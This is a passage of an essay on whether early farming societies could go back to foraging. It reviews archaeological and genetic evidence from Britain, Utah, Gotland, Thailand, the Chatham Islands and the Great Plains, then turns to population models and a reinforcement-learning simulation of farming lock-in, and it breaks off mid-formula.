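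The climatic explanation has a problem with timing. Warmer conditions returned around 3200 BC and lasted, with interruptions, for about three centuries. Stevens and Fuller allow for a short revival of cereals on the mainland in this period, but think the general move away from cereals continued. If they are right, better weather was not enough to bring farmers back. This would be a case of hysteresis, in which a change reverses only after conditions improve beyond the point at which it began. The mainlanders could have obtained barley from the islands until about 2850 BC. Grooved Ware probably originated in Orkney and spread as far as southern England, so the two populations were in contact. People who had built their year around herds and hazelnuts may have had little reason to start sowing again.

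### Was it a way out of farming?

If Stevens and Fuller are right, people gave up a staple they had grown for more than 600 years, or over 20 generations. Harari argues that the first farmers could not go back partly because nobody remembered any other way of living. Nobody in Britain in 3300 BC remembered life before cereals either, but they did not need that memory to give cereals up, because they had never stopped gathering hazelnuts.

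They went on keeping cattle, pigs and sheep and did not become foragers again. They were still committed farmers by the definition used here if these animals supplied most of their food. Rowley-Conwy and colleagues mention signs in the pottery that people relied less on milk in the later Neolithic, so it isn't clear that dairy products made up for the lost grain. Meat and wild plants may have replaced it, or there may have been fewer people to feed. The British case can show that a population dependent on both crops and animals could give up the crops, but not whether it could have given up the animals too.

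It is also unclear whether people had much choice. The population could have fallen to a quarter of its earlier size without a catastrophe such as mass starvation. If the fall took 200 years, the population shrank by about 0.7% a year, and a community of 150 would have lost roughly one more person each year than it gained. Poor nutrition, disease, smaller families or emigration could each have caused this. A smaller population would also have had more land and more hazel trees per person, making it easier to live without grain.

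The order of events would help show whether people ate less grain by choice or necessity. If they did so while their numbers were still growing, hunger was probably not the cause. Stevens and Fuller date a shift toward wild foods to about 3650 BC, during a period of population growth, and the steep fall in population only to after 3350 BC. But elsewhere in the same paper they date the downturn in both cereals and population to between 3600 and 3350 BC. Bishop criticises them for this inconsistency, and dates with margins of a century or more are unlikely to resolve it.

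Stonehenge counts against the idea that people who gave up cereals became helpless. Its builders gathered enough labour and food to move and raise enormous stones, apparently without much grain. This does not show that life had improved for most of them, since a society can build great monuments while many of its members are hungry or working under orders.

### Who brought cereals back?

Around 2450 BC, the Bell Beaker people, named after their bell-shaped pots, began to arrive from the continent, and cereals reappeared in small amounts at about the same time. At Boscombe Down, near Stonehenge, the dated plant food from two Neolithic pits is hazelnut shell from between 2880 and 2490 BC. A later pit with Beaker pottery contained barley and emmer, and the barley dates to 2290–2140 BC.

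In 2018 the geneticist Iñigo Olalde and colleagues estimated from ancient DNA that newcomers replaced about 90% of the ancestry of Britain's population within a few centuries. The people who took up cereals again were therefore descended mostly from the newcomers, not from those who had given them up. The return of cereals looks largely like population replacement, so Britain is poor evidence that a people can leave cereal farming and later resume it.

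The Beaker migration does not explain why cereals disappeared, because they had become scarce at least 400 years before it began. British genomes show no population replacement on a similar scale between the arrival of the first farmers and the Beaker migration, so the herders of 3000 BC were more likely descendants of those farmers than newcomers who had replaced them. But there are few genomes from the centuries just before the Beaker migration, because people then often cremated their dead.

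The Beaker migrants largely replaced these herders but grew little grain themselves at first, whereas Diamond would expect grain farmers to have overwhelmed the herders by outbreeding them. Stevens and Fuller date the great expansion of cereals and population to about 1500 BC, some 900 years after the Beaker migration began. At Heathrow, west of London, most of the dated grain comes from the ditches and waterholes of a field system in use around that time. Cereal farming has been widespread in the British Isles ever since.

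## Where else was farming given up, and by whom?

The herders of Neolithic Britain gave up at most part of farming. A few other peoples seem to have gone further and lived almost entirely on wild food, either where people had once farmed or after their own ancestors had farmed elsewhere. In each case, it matters whether the farmers changed their way of life or other people replaced them.

### Maize at its northern edge

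Graeber and Wengrow's main example of farming in retreat is the American Southwest. The Fremont are a well-studied case on the northern edge of that region. Archaeologists use the name for people who lived on the Colorado Plateau and in the Great Basin, the dry country between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada, mostly in what is now Utah. Madsen and Simms (1998), in *The Fremont complex*, date them to between about 2,100 and 500 years ago and describe a mixture of full-time farmers, full-time foragers and people who switched between the two with the seasons. Some people also changed from full-time farming to full-time foraging, or the reverse. This variety lasted for about a thousand years and ended when people in the region stopped farming.

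This is very close to what Graeber and Wengrow mean by play farming, and Madsen and Simms suggest comparing it with the beginnings of farming elsewhere. But they warn that relations between Fremont farmers and foragers are hard to detect in the archaeological record. A camp of full-time foragers and the hunting camp of a farming family could leave much the same remains. Madsen and Simms therefore rely partly on a model of the circumstances in which each way of life would have been worthwhile.

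Barlow (2002), in *Predicting Maize Agriculture among the Fremont*, used data from Latin American maize farmers to estimate how much food energy people got for their work, and compared the results with hunting and gathering in the Fremont region. Growing maize returned about as much energy for the work as collecting many of the local wild plants. Intensive farming returned much less, and was closest to gathering the small seeds that foragers usually leave until last.

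In Barlow's model, how much people farm depends mainly on what they would gain from more time in the field, and much less on the size of the harvest. Suppose an hour of planting brings in 1,000 calories, an hour of extra weeding 300, and an hour of digging wild roots 600. People will plant some maize, leave the weeds and dig roots. If roots become so scarce that an hour of digging brings in only 250 calories, people will stay and weed. Barlow concludes that people should farm more as the better wild foods run short, and less only when they have something better to do.

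This gives the trap narrative a clear mechanism. People whose numbers have grown on maize, and who have hunted out the local deer, have no better source of food, so they keep farming even if they live badly. They can stop farming if the deer recover, if many of their neighbours die or move away, or if a new source of food appears. A drought could make farming nearly worthless without making foraging any easier.

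The carbon in human bones offers a more direct test. *Fremont Corn Agriculture* (Coltrain 1993) used it because plant remains and pollen had not settled how much maize the Fremont ate. The pilot study suggested that maize may have been an important food "in certain contexts", which fits a population whose members had different diets. To find a farmer who became a forager, researchers would need to compare tissues from the same body. Tooth enamel forms in childhood, while bone renews itself over many years, so signs of maize in the enamel and of foraged food in the bone would point to a change of diet during life. It would still be unclear whether a whole community had changed its diet or one person had married into another community.

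### What happened to the Fremont?

Maize farming had ended in most of Utah by about AD 1300. Maize had always been difficult to grow there. Codding and colleagues (2022) found that farming began in the Great Basin 300 to 400 years later than on the Colorado Plateau, which suggests that farmers occupied the better land first. One would expect them to give up the worse land first too. Researchers have closely studied how drought affected early farming in the Southwest. Thomson (2020) also looked at temperature, because maize needs enough warmth to ripen and the climate was shifting toward the cooler, less predictable Little Ice Age.

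When Europeans arrived, most people in the Great Basin were foragers who spoke Numic languages, including the Utes, Paiutes and Shoshone. In 1982 Robert Bettinger and Martin Baumhoff argued that Numic speakers had spread from south-eastern California by outcompeting people who concentrated on large game. Numic speakers put more work into small seeds and other laborious foods, so more of them could live on the same land.

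Graeber and Wengrow cite Bettinger and Baumhoff's paper on the spread of the Numic speakers in the same passage as the farmers who gradually abandoned maize and beans. But Bettinger and Baumhoff explain how newcomers took over land, and farmers who lost their land that way did not choose to go back to foraging. The Numic spread is awkward for Diamond because foragers expanded, but it is not evidence that farmers were free to stop farming.

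Nobody is sure when the Numic speakers arrived, or even whether they came from elsewhere. According to *Archaeometric studies on rock art at four sites*, Bettinger and Baumhoff proposed that they arrived as late as 500 to 700 years ago, while other researchers have argued that the ancestors of the Eastern Shoshone had lived in Wyoming for 10,000 years. *Ancient human mitochondrial DNA and radiocarbon analysis of archived quids* dates the spread earlier, to 700 to 950 years ago, and places its start in the Owens Valley, where the Paiute irrigated wild roots. The newcomers could have caused the end of farming in much of Utah if the earlier dates are right, but not if the later ones are, because farming there had already ended by then.

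Ancient DNA has not settled the matter. In *Ancient DNA Evidence Supports Prehistoric Theory*, the University of California, Davis, reports that Kaestle and Smith found that Nevada's prehistoric inhabitants did not match the Utes, Paiutes and Shoshone who live in the area now, and were more like Native Americans from California's Central Valley. But in 2018 the geneticist J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found that people in western Nevada had a largely continuous ancestry over some 9,000 years. A person who lived there around AD 1289 had some additional ancestry related to peoples of Mexico, perhaps from small groups who moved in without replacing the local people. The Fallon Paiute-Shoshone Tribe has long held that its ancestors always lived in the area. All this evidence comes from Nevada, mostly west of the Fremont farms, so it reveals little about what became of the maize growers.

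Yanicki's (2019) doctoral thesis compares two sites near the Great Salt Lake from the period when farming ended. Bison hunters with links to the ancestors of the Apache and Navajo lived at Promontory Cave 1 in the thirteenth century, while Fremont people at Chournos Springs lived on food from the wetlands. The two groups influenced each other. Yanicki argues that the hunters were recruiting Fremont people, some of whom kept their identity through the food they ate and the crafts that women practised. If those recruits came from farming families, they gave up farming by joining another people, rather than simply reverting to foraging or being replaced. But they may have come from families that had always foraged.

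The name "Fremont" is a further problem because, as Simms complains in *Fremont Transitions*, it confuses people's objects and economy with their language and ethnicity. If archaeologists recognise the Fremont partly by their maize, a family that stopped growing it would drop out of the Fremont record and seem to have vanished, even if it never moved.

Some Fremont farmers probably became foragers, as Madsen and Simms think, but no one has a good estimate of how many. The rest may have died, moved or joined other groups. Elsewhere in the Southwest, many farmers certainly moved. The villagers who left the Mesa Verde area in the late thirteenth century went mainly south, and their Pueblo descendants in New Mexico and Arizona still grow maize. Counting empty villages therefore exaggerates how many people gave up crops.

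### Seal hunters on the farmers' coast

Farmers reached east-central Sweden around 4000 BC, grew barley and wheat, and kept animals. About 700 years later they withdrew southward, possibly because summers were getting cooler. The people who lived there next hunted seals, fished and caught seabirds, which can make it look as if the farmers had turned to the sea. Archaeologists call these people the Pitted Ware culture, after the pits that decorate their pots. On Gotland, a large Baltic island, researchers once thought that a single population switched between the two ways of life with the seasons.

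Ancient DNA has ruled out that explanation for Gotland. In *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers*, Fraser, Sanchez-Quinto and colleagues (2026) compared 19 people from three Pitted Ware sites with six farmers from a stone tomb, the Ansarve dolmen. The two populations shared the island for more than 500 years, between about 3300 and 2800 BC. The Pitted Ware people descended mainly from Scandinavia's earlier hunter-gatherers. In the best-fitting models, 31% to 36% of their ancestry came from a population like the Ansarve farmers.

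Even that overstates their descent from the people who brought farming to Europe, because the Ansarve farmers also had forager ancestors. The farmer with the best-preserved genome had about 38% forager ancestry, with an error range of 11% to 45%. If 38% is typical, only about a fifth of Pitted Ware ancestry comes from the first European farmers.

Fraser and colleagues also estimated that most of the mixing happened after farmers reached Scandinavia but before the Pitted Ware culture appeared on Gotland. Five of the 19 sealers had more recent farmer ancestry, which could have come from neighbours on the island. But a method that can detect relatives as distant as the seventh degree detected none between the sealers and these neighbours.

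A minority of farmers may therefore have joined the foragers in the fourth millennium BC and taken up their way of life. But the genomes would look the same if foragers had children with farmers and raised them as foragers. Mixing varied from place to place. *Vittrup Man* describes two men from Neolithic Denmark whose DNA clusters with that of much earlier Norwegian and Swedish hunter-gatherers and shows none of the shift toward farmers seen on Gotland.

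The Pitted Ware people took up a little farming. In *Maritime Hunter-Gatherers Adopt Cultivation at the Farming Extreme of Northern Europe*, Vanhanen, Gustafsson and colleagues (2019) dated charred cereals from Pitted Ware sites, some of them on the small islands of Åland, between Sweden and Finland, where there was no sign of earlier cultivation. The nearest farming settlement was by then about 370 kilometres away, so Vanhanen and colleagues argue that the sealers grew the grain themselves. They still ate mainly wild food, mostly from the sea, and the cereals may have been for feasts.

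The Pitted Ware culture is therefore poor evidence for reversion, although nobody has tested the DNA of the people who replaced the farmers in east-central Sweden. It is much better evidence that foragers could outlast farmers, since only the Pitted Ware culture remained on Gotland after about 2700 BC. Disease may have contributed to the farmers' decline, but Fraser and colleagues found traces of plague bacteria in both populations.

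### The Mlabri and the children on the raft

The Mlabri of northern Thailand come much closer to a real return to foraging. They number a few hundred at most. Traditionally, they lived in the mountain forests, slept in bamboo shelters thatched with banana leaves, and moved every few days, when the leaves turned yellow.

Oota and colleagues argued that the Mlabri descend from farmers, partly because the Mlabri have so little genetic variety. They sequenced a short stretch of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, in 58 Mlabri and found no differences. No other known human population lacked variation in that stretch. Among 54 Mlabri men, they found only four types of Y chromosome, which men inherit from their fathers, and these formed two pairs of closely related types.

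Mutations build up over time, so a group with little genetic variation probably has recent common ancestors. Oota and colleagues estimate that the common ancestor of the maternal line lived about 770 years ago and that of the Y chromosomes about 490 years ago. The ranges are wide, from 250 to 4,270 years for the maternal line and from 170 to 1,290 years for the Y chromosomes.

To estimate the number of founding women, Oota and colleagues assumed that the Mlabri came from a population as varied as one of the farming hill tribes. They drew a few people from it at random and checked whether they all had the same mitochondrial type. With the Akha as the model, two people matched in 24.3% of trials and three in 0.7%, so they concluded that there were at most two unrelated founding women. The 0.7% figure must be too low, because if two random people match 24.3% of the time, three must match at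 least 0.243², or about 5.9%, of the time. This makes three founding women harder to rule out, but a very small founding group is still the best explanation. A separate calculation gave one as the most likely number of founding women.

A small founding group could also have been the last survivors of an old foraging people, but Oota and colleagues had other reasons to think that the founders came from farmers. Foragers with a long separate history, such as the !Kung of southern Africa, tend to have mitochondrial types that their farming neighbours lack, whereas the Mlabri type also occurs among farming peoples in the region. The Mlabri language seems to have developed within the past thousand years from Tin, the language of the Htin, who are highland farmers. In a story told by one Htin group, villagers expelled two children several hundred years ago and sent them down a river on a raft,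 and the children escaped into the forest and became the first Mlabri.

Waters objected that the study had compared the Mlabri with the wrong farmers, hill tribes who lived hundreds of kilometres to the west and had no known contact with them. Xu, Kangwanpong and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic evidence supports linguistic affinity of Mlabri*, answered much of this objection by testing more than 50,000 genetic markers in 13 populations from Thailand, including the Htin. They found that the Htin were the Mlabri's closest relatives. They said their data could not prove that the Mlabri had once farmed, but that if the Mlabri had, their founders most likely came from the Htin.

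Kutanan, Kampuansai and colleagues (2018), in *Contrasting maternal and paternal genetic variation of hunter-gatherer groups in Thailand*, then read complete mitochondrial genomes from 18 Mlabri and long stretches of the Y chromosome from ten. They traced the group to one maternal and two paternal lines within about the past thousand years, and also thought the founders were probably Htin or close relatives. The Maniq, foragers in southern Thailand, had old lineages that they shared with other indigenous foragers of the region. One would expect the same of the Mlabri if they came from an ancient foraging people.

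The Mlabri now seem very likely to descend from farmers, but those farmers may have had the mixed highland economy that Waters described. If the founders came from villages where everyone knew how to live off the forest, they would have had much less to learn than people from a grain-growing town. Oota and colleagues suggest that the founding group may have been too small to farm. The Mlabri traded forest products with farmers for rice and cloth. Their case shows that a few people could leave farming and that their descendants could live as foragers for centuries, but it is weak evidence that a whole village could do the same.

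Few other living foragers have such strong evidence of descent from farmers. Oota and colleagues list the Guajá of lowland Amazonia and the Sirionó of Bolivia as possible cases, but call both controversial.

### Crops that would not grow, and horses that changed the hunt

The Moriori are the clearest case of a whole people who lived without their ancestors' staple crops. Their Polynesian ancestors grew sweet potato, taro and yams. Around 500 years ago, some of them settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, which were too cold for these crops. The Moriori lived on seals, fish, shellfish and seabirds. They also ate the kernels of kopi trees, which their ancestors had brought from New Zealand and planted in groves, so they did not give up every kind of cultivation. Oota and colleagues mention a similar change on New Zealand's South Island, and attribute both changes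 to rich seas as well as to crops that would not grow.

We know without ancient DNA that the Moriori came from farming people. But their situation was very different from the one Harari describes. They arrived in small numbers on islands full of wild food, and did not have to feed a dense population that had grown through farming. About 2,000 Moriori lived there when Europeans first landed in 1791.

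In 1835 some 900 Māori from New Zealand invaded the Chatham Islands, killed many of the Moriori and enslaved the rest. The invaders grew potatoes, which do well in the cold. The Moriori had lived without farming for centuries, but they could not keep their land. Diamond tells their story in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* as an example of what farming societies do to their neighbours.

The Cheyenne of North America also gave up farming. In the eighteenth century many of them lived in earth-lodge villages on the Sheyenne River in what is now North Dakota, where they grew maize and hunted bison. An Ojibwe chief later told the fur trader David Thompson that his warriors had waited for the Cheyenne to ride out after bison and then burned their village. The Cheyenne moved west to the Missouri River and then onto the open plains. By the early nineteenth century most of them lived by hunting bison on horseback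 and, unlike the Pawnee, no longer returned home each autumn to harvest crops.

Attacks and epidemics made village life dangerous for the Cheyenne, while horses made hunting, which they already knew well, far more productive. This is close to what Barlow's model requires, since a better way of getting food had become available. Their history is a good example of reversion because written records and their own traditions connect the villagers with the later hunters.

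However, the Cheyenne still depended on farming. They relied on horses, domesticated animals that the Spanish had brought to the Americas, and traded meat and hides for maize with villages on the Missouri. Their new way of life lasted less than a century. By the 1880s commercial hunters had destroyed the bison herds and the United States had forced the Cheyenne onto reservations, where officials pressed them to farm.

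### Comparing the cases

| Case | What people dropped | What they kept | Likely cause | Same people? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Britain, after about 3300 BC | Most cereal growing | Cattle, pigs and hazelnuts | Wet, cool weather or poor soil | Probably | Migrants largely replaced them after 2450 BC |
| Fremont, by about AD 1300 in most of Utah | Maize farming | Hunting and gathering | Drought or cold, perhaps newcomers | Partly, at most | Numic-speaking foragers lived in the region when Europeans arrived |
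| Pitted Ware, from about 3300 BC | Little, since most of their ancestors were foragers | Sealing and fishing | Farmers withdrew, perhaps because of cooler summers | Mostly not | They grew a little grain; the culture ended about 2300 BC |
| Mlabri, within the past 1,000 years | Village farming | Forest foraging and trade with farmers | Expulsion, or too few people to farm | Yes, from a few founders | They foraged until recent times |
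| Moriori, from about AD 1500 | Tropical crops | Fishing, sealing and kopi groves | Cold climate and rich seas | Yes | Māori who grew potatoes conquered them in 1835 |
| Cheyenne, from the late 1700s | Maize villages | Bison hunting and trade for maize | Attacks, disease and horses | Yes | The United States forced them onto reservations |

The three clearest cases of people giving up farming are recent, and each involved a small population, a new environment or a new way to hunt. None was a crowded farming society that went back to wild food on the same land with the same tools. Some Fremont communities may fit that description, but the evidence is not good enough to identify them.

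Cases like these are also a biased sample of attempts to leave farming. If a prehistoric village stopped sowing for 15 years and then started again, radiocarbon dates with margins of several decades would not show the gap. If the villagers tried to live on wild food and starved, archaeologists would find an abandoned farming village, much as they would if everyone had moved to better fields.

Suppose 100 villages gave up their crops. Eighty went back to farming within 20 years, 15 starved or scattered, and five lived as foragers for centuries. Archaeologists might recognise only the last five, and would then think that attempts to leave farming were much rarer and safer than they were. Graeber and Wengrow can reasonably suspect that many short experiments have left no trace, but a defender of the trap narrative can say the same about failed attempts to escape.

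Even a successful return to foraging can leave almost no archaeological trace. The Mlabri left little behind at each camp except bamboo and yellowing leaves. If they had died out before anyone recorded their language or took a blood sample, archaeologists would probably never have known that a few people had left a farming village and that their descendants had lived in the forest for centuries.

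## What closes the way back from farming?

A village that had grown large on its crops would have found it harder to stop farming than the few founders of the Mlabri did. Several obstacles could have kept it farming, some built up over centuries and others within a few years.

### More people than wild food can feed

Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers. They take up farming, which gets ten times as much food from the same land, and eventually the valley holds 1,000 people. If they then gave up their crops, nine people in ten would lose their local food supply.

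A population growing at a steady rate *g* takes (ln 10)/*g* years, or about 2.3/*g*, to grow tenfold. That is about 2,300 years at 0.1% a year and 460 years at 0.5%. Going back to foraging becomes harder well before then.

| People in the valley | Years at 0.1% growth | Years at 0.5% growth | Share whom wild food could not feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 95 | 19 | 9% |
| 150 | 405 | 81 | 33% |
| 200 | 690 | 140 | 50% |
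| 500 | 1,610 | 320 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 460 | 90% |

In the first few decades, going back is easy because a few families can move away or everyone can eat slightly less. By the time the population has doubled, less than a third of the way through the period of growth, going back would leave half the people without food. They might not notice the growth, because at 0.1% a year a village of 200 gains about six people in a 30-year generation.

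Farmers can return to wild food if their population shrinks enough. If 900 of the 1,000 die in an epidemic or emigrate, wild food can feed the rest, provided there is still as much of it. But if the survivors go on farming and their numbers grow by 0.5% a year, half the population will depend on crops again within 140 years. Emigration helps only those who stay, since the 900 who leave need land too. A smaller fall may not be enough. If the valley's population fell to a quarter of its size, as Britain's may have done, 150 of the remaining 250 people would still need more than wild food.

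Polynesian history includes a case of emigration reopening the way back. Gardeners who settled Hawaii and New Zealand returned largely to foraging for a few centuries while their numbers were still low, as Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) note in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*

### How crowded were the first farmers?

A ratio of ten farmers to one forager is probably too low for much of Europe. *The ancient cline of haplogroup K implies that the Neolithic transition in Europe was mainly demic* uses maximum population densities from ethnographic data of 3,200 farmers or 160 foragers per map square. At that ratio of 20 to 1, a full return to foraging would leave 19 people in 20 without food.

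Archaeological estimates of density differ even more between farmers and foragers. *Approaching prehistoric demography* (Schmidt, Hilpert and colleagues 2020) estimates the number of early farmers from their houses, and the number of foragers from recorded group sizes and the distances over which groups carried stone for tools. It puts the first farmers of the Rhineland, shortly before 5000 BC, at 0.6 people per square kilometre across the region and 8.5 in densely settled areas. For European foragers between 14,000 and 11,700 years ago, it estimates only 0.0025 overall and about 0.011 in the core areas. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* uses a similar figure of 0.002 for foragers in Europe.

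These figures suggest a ratio in the hundreds, but they are not directly comparable. Schmidt and colleagues averaged the foragers over an area some 60 times larger than the farmers' region, including a great deal of empty country. The foragers also lived at the end of the ice age, when food was scarcer than in the woods the first farmers cleared.

The farmers did not fill their land either. Schmidt and colleagues calculate that each person in the core areas had 11.8 hectares available but needed only 2.35 for crops, pasture and buildings. People could have hunted and gathered on the rest, but they could not have lived on that alone. In the core areas of the late ice age, each forager had about 90 square kilometres, roughly a thousand times the nine or so spare hectares per farmer. If the warmer woods of the farming period produced ten times as much wild food per hectare, the spare land would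 have fed about one farmer in a hundred. Spreading out over the whole region, including the empty land between settled areas, would have raised that to nearly one in five.

### How fast did the numbers grow?

Farming seems to have raised birth rates. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes a study of 200 cemeteries by the demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, who estimated that the average number of births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10. If most of those children had survived, the population would have grown extremely fast, so many must have died young.

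Estimates of actual growth are much lower, and they differ. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* estimates growth of 0.04% a year for most of the Holocene and finds that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 5,800 years, so the first farmers would hardly have faced a population barrier.

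That long-term average probably hides much faster growth over short periods. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen 2020) compares archaeological estimates of about 0.04% to 0.3% a year with rates of 0.26% to 2% from censuses and other records of recent foragers. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and crashed every 50 to 100 years, then worked out what its radiocarbon record would look like. The record showed changes in the average but not the booms and crashes. They think forager populations can grow quickly for a while, but can grow over the long term only if the land produces more wild food.

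Records of single places show faster growth among farmers. In the Rhineland, Schmidt and colleagues found that settlements typically began with four houses and reached seven to ten after six generations. If a generation lasted 25 years and households stayed the same size, the population grew by about 0.4% to 0.6% a year. The settlements stayed at that size for another century, and people then abandoned them within two or three generations. The central Mediterranean had a longer boom. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* dates the start of the rise there to the arrival of farming about 8,100 years ago and its peak to 600 years later.

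These estimates rely on indirect evidence, and genetic evidence does not confirm them. *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes* (Miller, Manica and Amos, 2018) looked for Neolithic population growth in the mitochondrial DNA of more than 1,700 living people and found no changes in population size that matched the arrival of farming. Mitochondrial DNA may be a poor guide to this period, because migration and the mixing of populations also affect it. Nobody can give a single date by which population growth had ruled out a return to foraging. It could have happened within a few centuries in a fast-growing village, or taken thousands of years in a region where booms and crashes cancelled out.

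### Scarce game, lost skills and cleared fields

Farmers can use up the wild food they would need if they stopped farming. Richerson and colleagues point out that people who get some of their calories from plants can live at higher densities, and so can hunt big game down to a level that would not support specialised hunters. In the illustrative valley, if hunting and clearing halved the supply of wild food, the land would feed only 50 foragers, and returning to foraging would leave 95% of the 1,000 farmers without food.

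Foragers can run short of food in the same way. Tallavaara and Jørgensen describe the Sámi of northern Finland, who lived mainly by hunting and fishing in the seventeenth century. Their numbers rose quickly and then crashed between 1645 and 1655, when communities complained of hunger and a lack of game. Farmers who went back to hunting would have faced similar risks.

Wild food recovers if people leave it alone long enough. Deer can multiply within a few years, while nut trees take decades to grow. Farming can even improve the supply, as it did on old garden plots in Amazonia. A small group of farmers surrounded by woodland would therefore have found it easier to return to foraging than a large group that had cleared it.

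Lost foraging skills are harder to see in the archaeological record. Richerson and colleagues note that many wild plants are toxic or low in protein, so people need time to work out a balanced diet from them. Someone who has only grown wheat may not know which roots are safe, how to make acorns edible or where fish gather in a dry year. A mistake could be fatal, and people would do best to learn these skills before a crop fails.

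Farmers had to forget a great deal about foraging before lost skills became a barrier to going back. Many, like the Pawnee, still hunted or gathered every year. Villagers could also learn from foragers who lived nearby, especially if the two groups intermarried. Lost skills would have mattered most where everyone within reach had farmed for generations.

Continuing to farm a cleared field takes less work than starting a new one. Suppose two families have the same skills and the same wild food, and differ only in that one has already cleared a plot. Either family can get the same amount of food from 60 days of foraging a year or 50 days of work on an existing plot. Clearing a new plot adds the equivalent of 20 days a year over its useful life. The family with a plot will keep farming because that takes 10 fewer days than foraging, while the other will keep foraging because farming would take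 it 70 days.

This advantage disappears when the soil wears out or trees grow back over the plot. It was also small for people who sowed on fresh river mud, since they had little to clear. Stored grain ties people to a place while they guard it, but it could also feed a family through its first bad year of foraging. In later societies, rulers who lived on grain taxes could also force farmers to stay in the fields.

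### Neighbours and the competitive ratchet

Villagers who overcome all these obstacles still need somewhere to forage. Foraging takes far more land than farming, and if other farmers have occupied the surrounding country, they will have to share it, fight for it or go somewhere else.

Richerson and colleagues base their argument on this kind of competition. They think farming was impossible in the last ice age and, in the long run, "compulsory" in the Holocene. Ice-age climates were dry and could change sharply within a decade or two. The air held only about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, so plants grew less well. People could not rely on a few crops when a run of failures might follow a good decade.

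Once the climate settled, a group that got more food from its land could support more people. It could then buy out its neighbours, persuade them to farm or drive them away. Even peaceful farmers harmed nearby foragers by taking the best game and wild plants. Any group that did not keep up risked losing its land to one that did. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet.

Richerson and colleagues also calculate how soon land fills up, using the same formula that describes how tough ears spread through a wheat field. A population that starts at 1% of what the land can support and can grow by at most 1% a year reaches 99% in about 920 years. If an invention then doubles the food supply, people fill the extra room in about 460 years. Because this is quick by archaeological standards, they conclude that population pressure was nearly always high and that the pace of change depended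 on how fast people found better ways of getting food.

The model by Richerson and colleagues also allows people to go back. People improve their methods when income per person falls below a threshold, and give up some of the improvements when it rises above. In the example plotted, the threshold is 20% of the maximum income, and people need 10% to survive. Under the model's equations, long-run income is about 12%, so people have little to spare and no reason to give up their improvements. An epidemic that left more land for each survivor could raise income above the threshold, and people would then begin to drop the more demanding methods until their numbers recovered.

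The ratchet is therefore a claim about competition between groups over centuries. A village can still give up its crops, though its descendants may lose their land to neighbouring farmers. Richerson and colleagues accept that farmers sometimes returned to foraging, but they call such reversals "rare" and list the Great Basin, southern Sweden and the Polynesian islands as examples.

The claim is hard to refute because "in the long run" sets no time limit. People in California and Australia did not farm until Europeans conquered them, and Richerson and colleagues treat both as places where the process was slow. Their argument would be easier to test if it predicted how long a region could go without farming.

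*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly farmers took over in three regions by fitting a population model to the radiocarbon record. In the model, foragers and farmers each grow towards a limit and lose people at a rate that depends on the product of the two groups' sizes. The losses can come from violence, disease, damaged hunting grounds or people moving away, and some of the lost foragers become farmers.

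In eastern Iberia, farmers outnumbered foragers after about 175 years, and foragers disappeared after about 341. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, the same changes took about 417 and 523 years, and in Denmark about 458 and 735. The Danish figure for the foragers' disappearance is the least secure, because some foragers remained at the end of the period in more than half of the model runs that fitted the Danish evidence.

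These results suggest that neighbours could close off a return to foraging within a few centuries, sometimes sooner than a village's own growth would. They do not show how often farmers tried to return, because Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues left movement from farming to foraging out of the model, although they acknowledge that it happened, and considered only outcomes in which the farmers survived when fitting it.

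Neighbours stop being a barrier if they die out, move away or let newcomers join them. Some places were also too cold or dry to attract farmers, and others, like the Chatham Islands, were hard for them to reach.

### Four artificial foragers learn to farm

Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether farming can become locked in without most of these barriers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to get more of them. The agents were simulated foragers, each run by its own neural network.

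Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 squares with a patch of water in the middle. Three kinds of plant grow there. The first is a potential crop that gives a high reward, especially if an agent waters it. It is uncommon because the second plant, a weed that gives no reward, crowds it out. The third is a wild food plant that springs up at random, gives a low reward and needs no care. In most of the experiments, four agents share the grid. They can walk, carry water and seeds, harvest plants and protect the squares around them, and each sees only its own surroundings.

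The agents learned to farm without being programmed to. Early in training, they wandered about eating the wild plant. When it was scarce, they gradually learned to pull up weeds in summer and spread water and crop seeds in winter. They moved around less and ate less wild food. They learned to farm only if their training gave enough weight to future rewards. At the setting that led to farming, a reward 100 steps away kept about 90% of its value. Each season lasted 20 steps, so the later reward justified work done in winter.

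To test for lock-in, Hamon and colleagues slowly reduced the growth of the wild plant during training and then raised it again. The agents foraged while wild food was plentiful and took up farming when it became scarce. When wild food returned to its earlier level, they kept farming.

Only what the agents had learned carried over from one round of 1,024 steps to the next. The program started each round with a fresh grid, so worn-out land and cleared fields cannot explain this result. Hamon and colleagues attribute the lock-in to feedback between population size, changes to the environment and the food supply, but population growth cannot explain the result here because there were four agents throughout.

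The agents may have kept farming because it brought higher rewards. Hamon and colleagues say that farming could bring higher rewards even where wild food is abundant, but agents rarely discover it because foraging already works well enough. If so, the agents were stuck in foraging until scarcity pushed them to farm. That is nearly the opposite of Diamond's story, in which farming left people worse off. A closer test of the trap narrative would be to make farming less rewarding than foraging once wild food had recovered, and see whether the agents switched back.

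### Two thresholds

Hamon and colleagues also wrote a simpler set of equations, without learning, to examine the lock-in. These equations show hysteresis, meaning that for a change to reverse, conditions must go back past the point at which it began. They track the share of people who farm and the share of land that each kind of plant covers. People move towards whichever way of life leaves them better off. The effort of weeding and tending counts against farming, while the effort of searching counts against foraging and rises as wild food becomes scarcer.

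The main control is *μ*, the rate at which wild plants grow back. If *H* is the rate at which people come across and remove wild plants, and the remaining constant is 1, as in the published example, wild plants settle at a share of the land equal to

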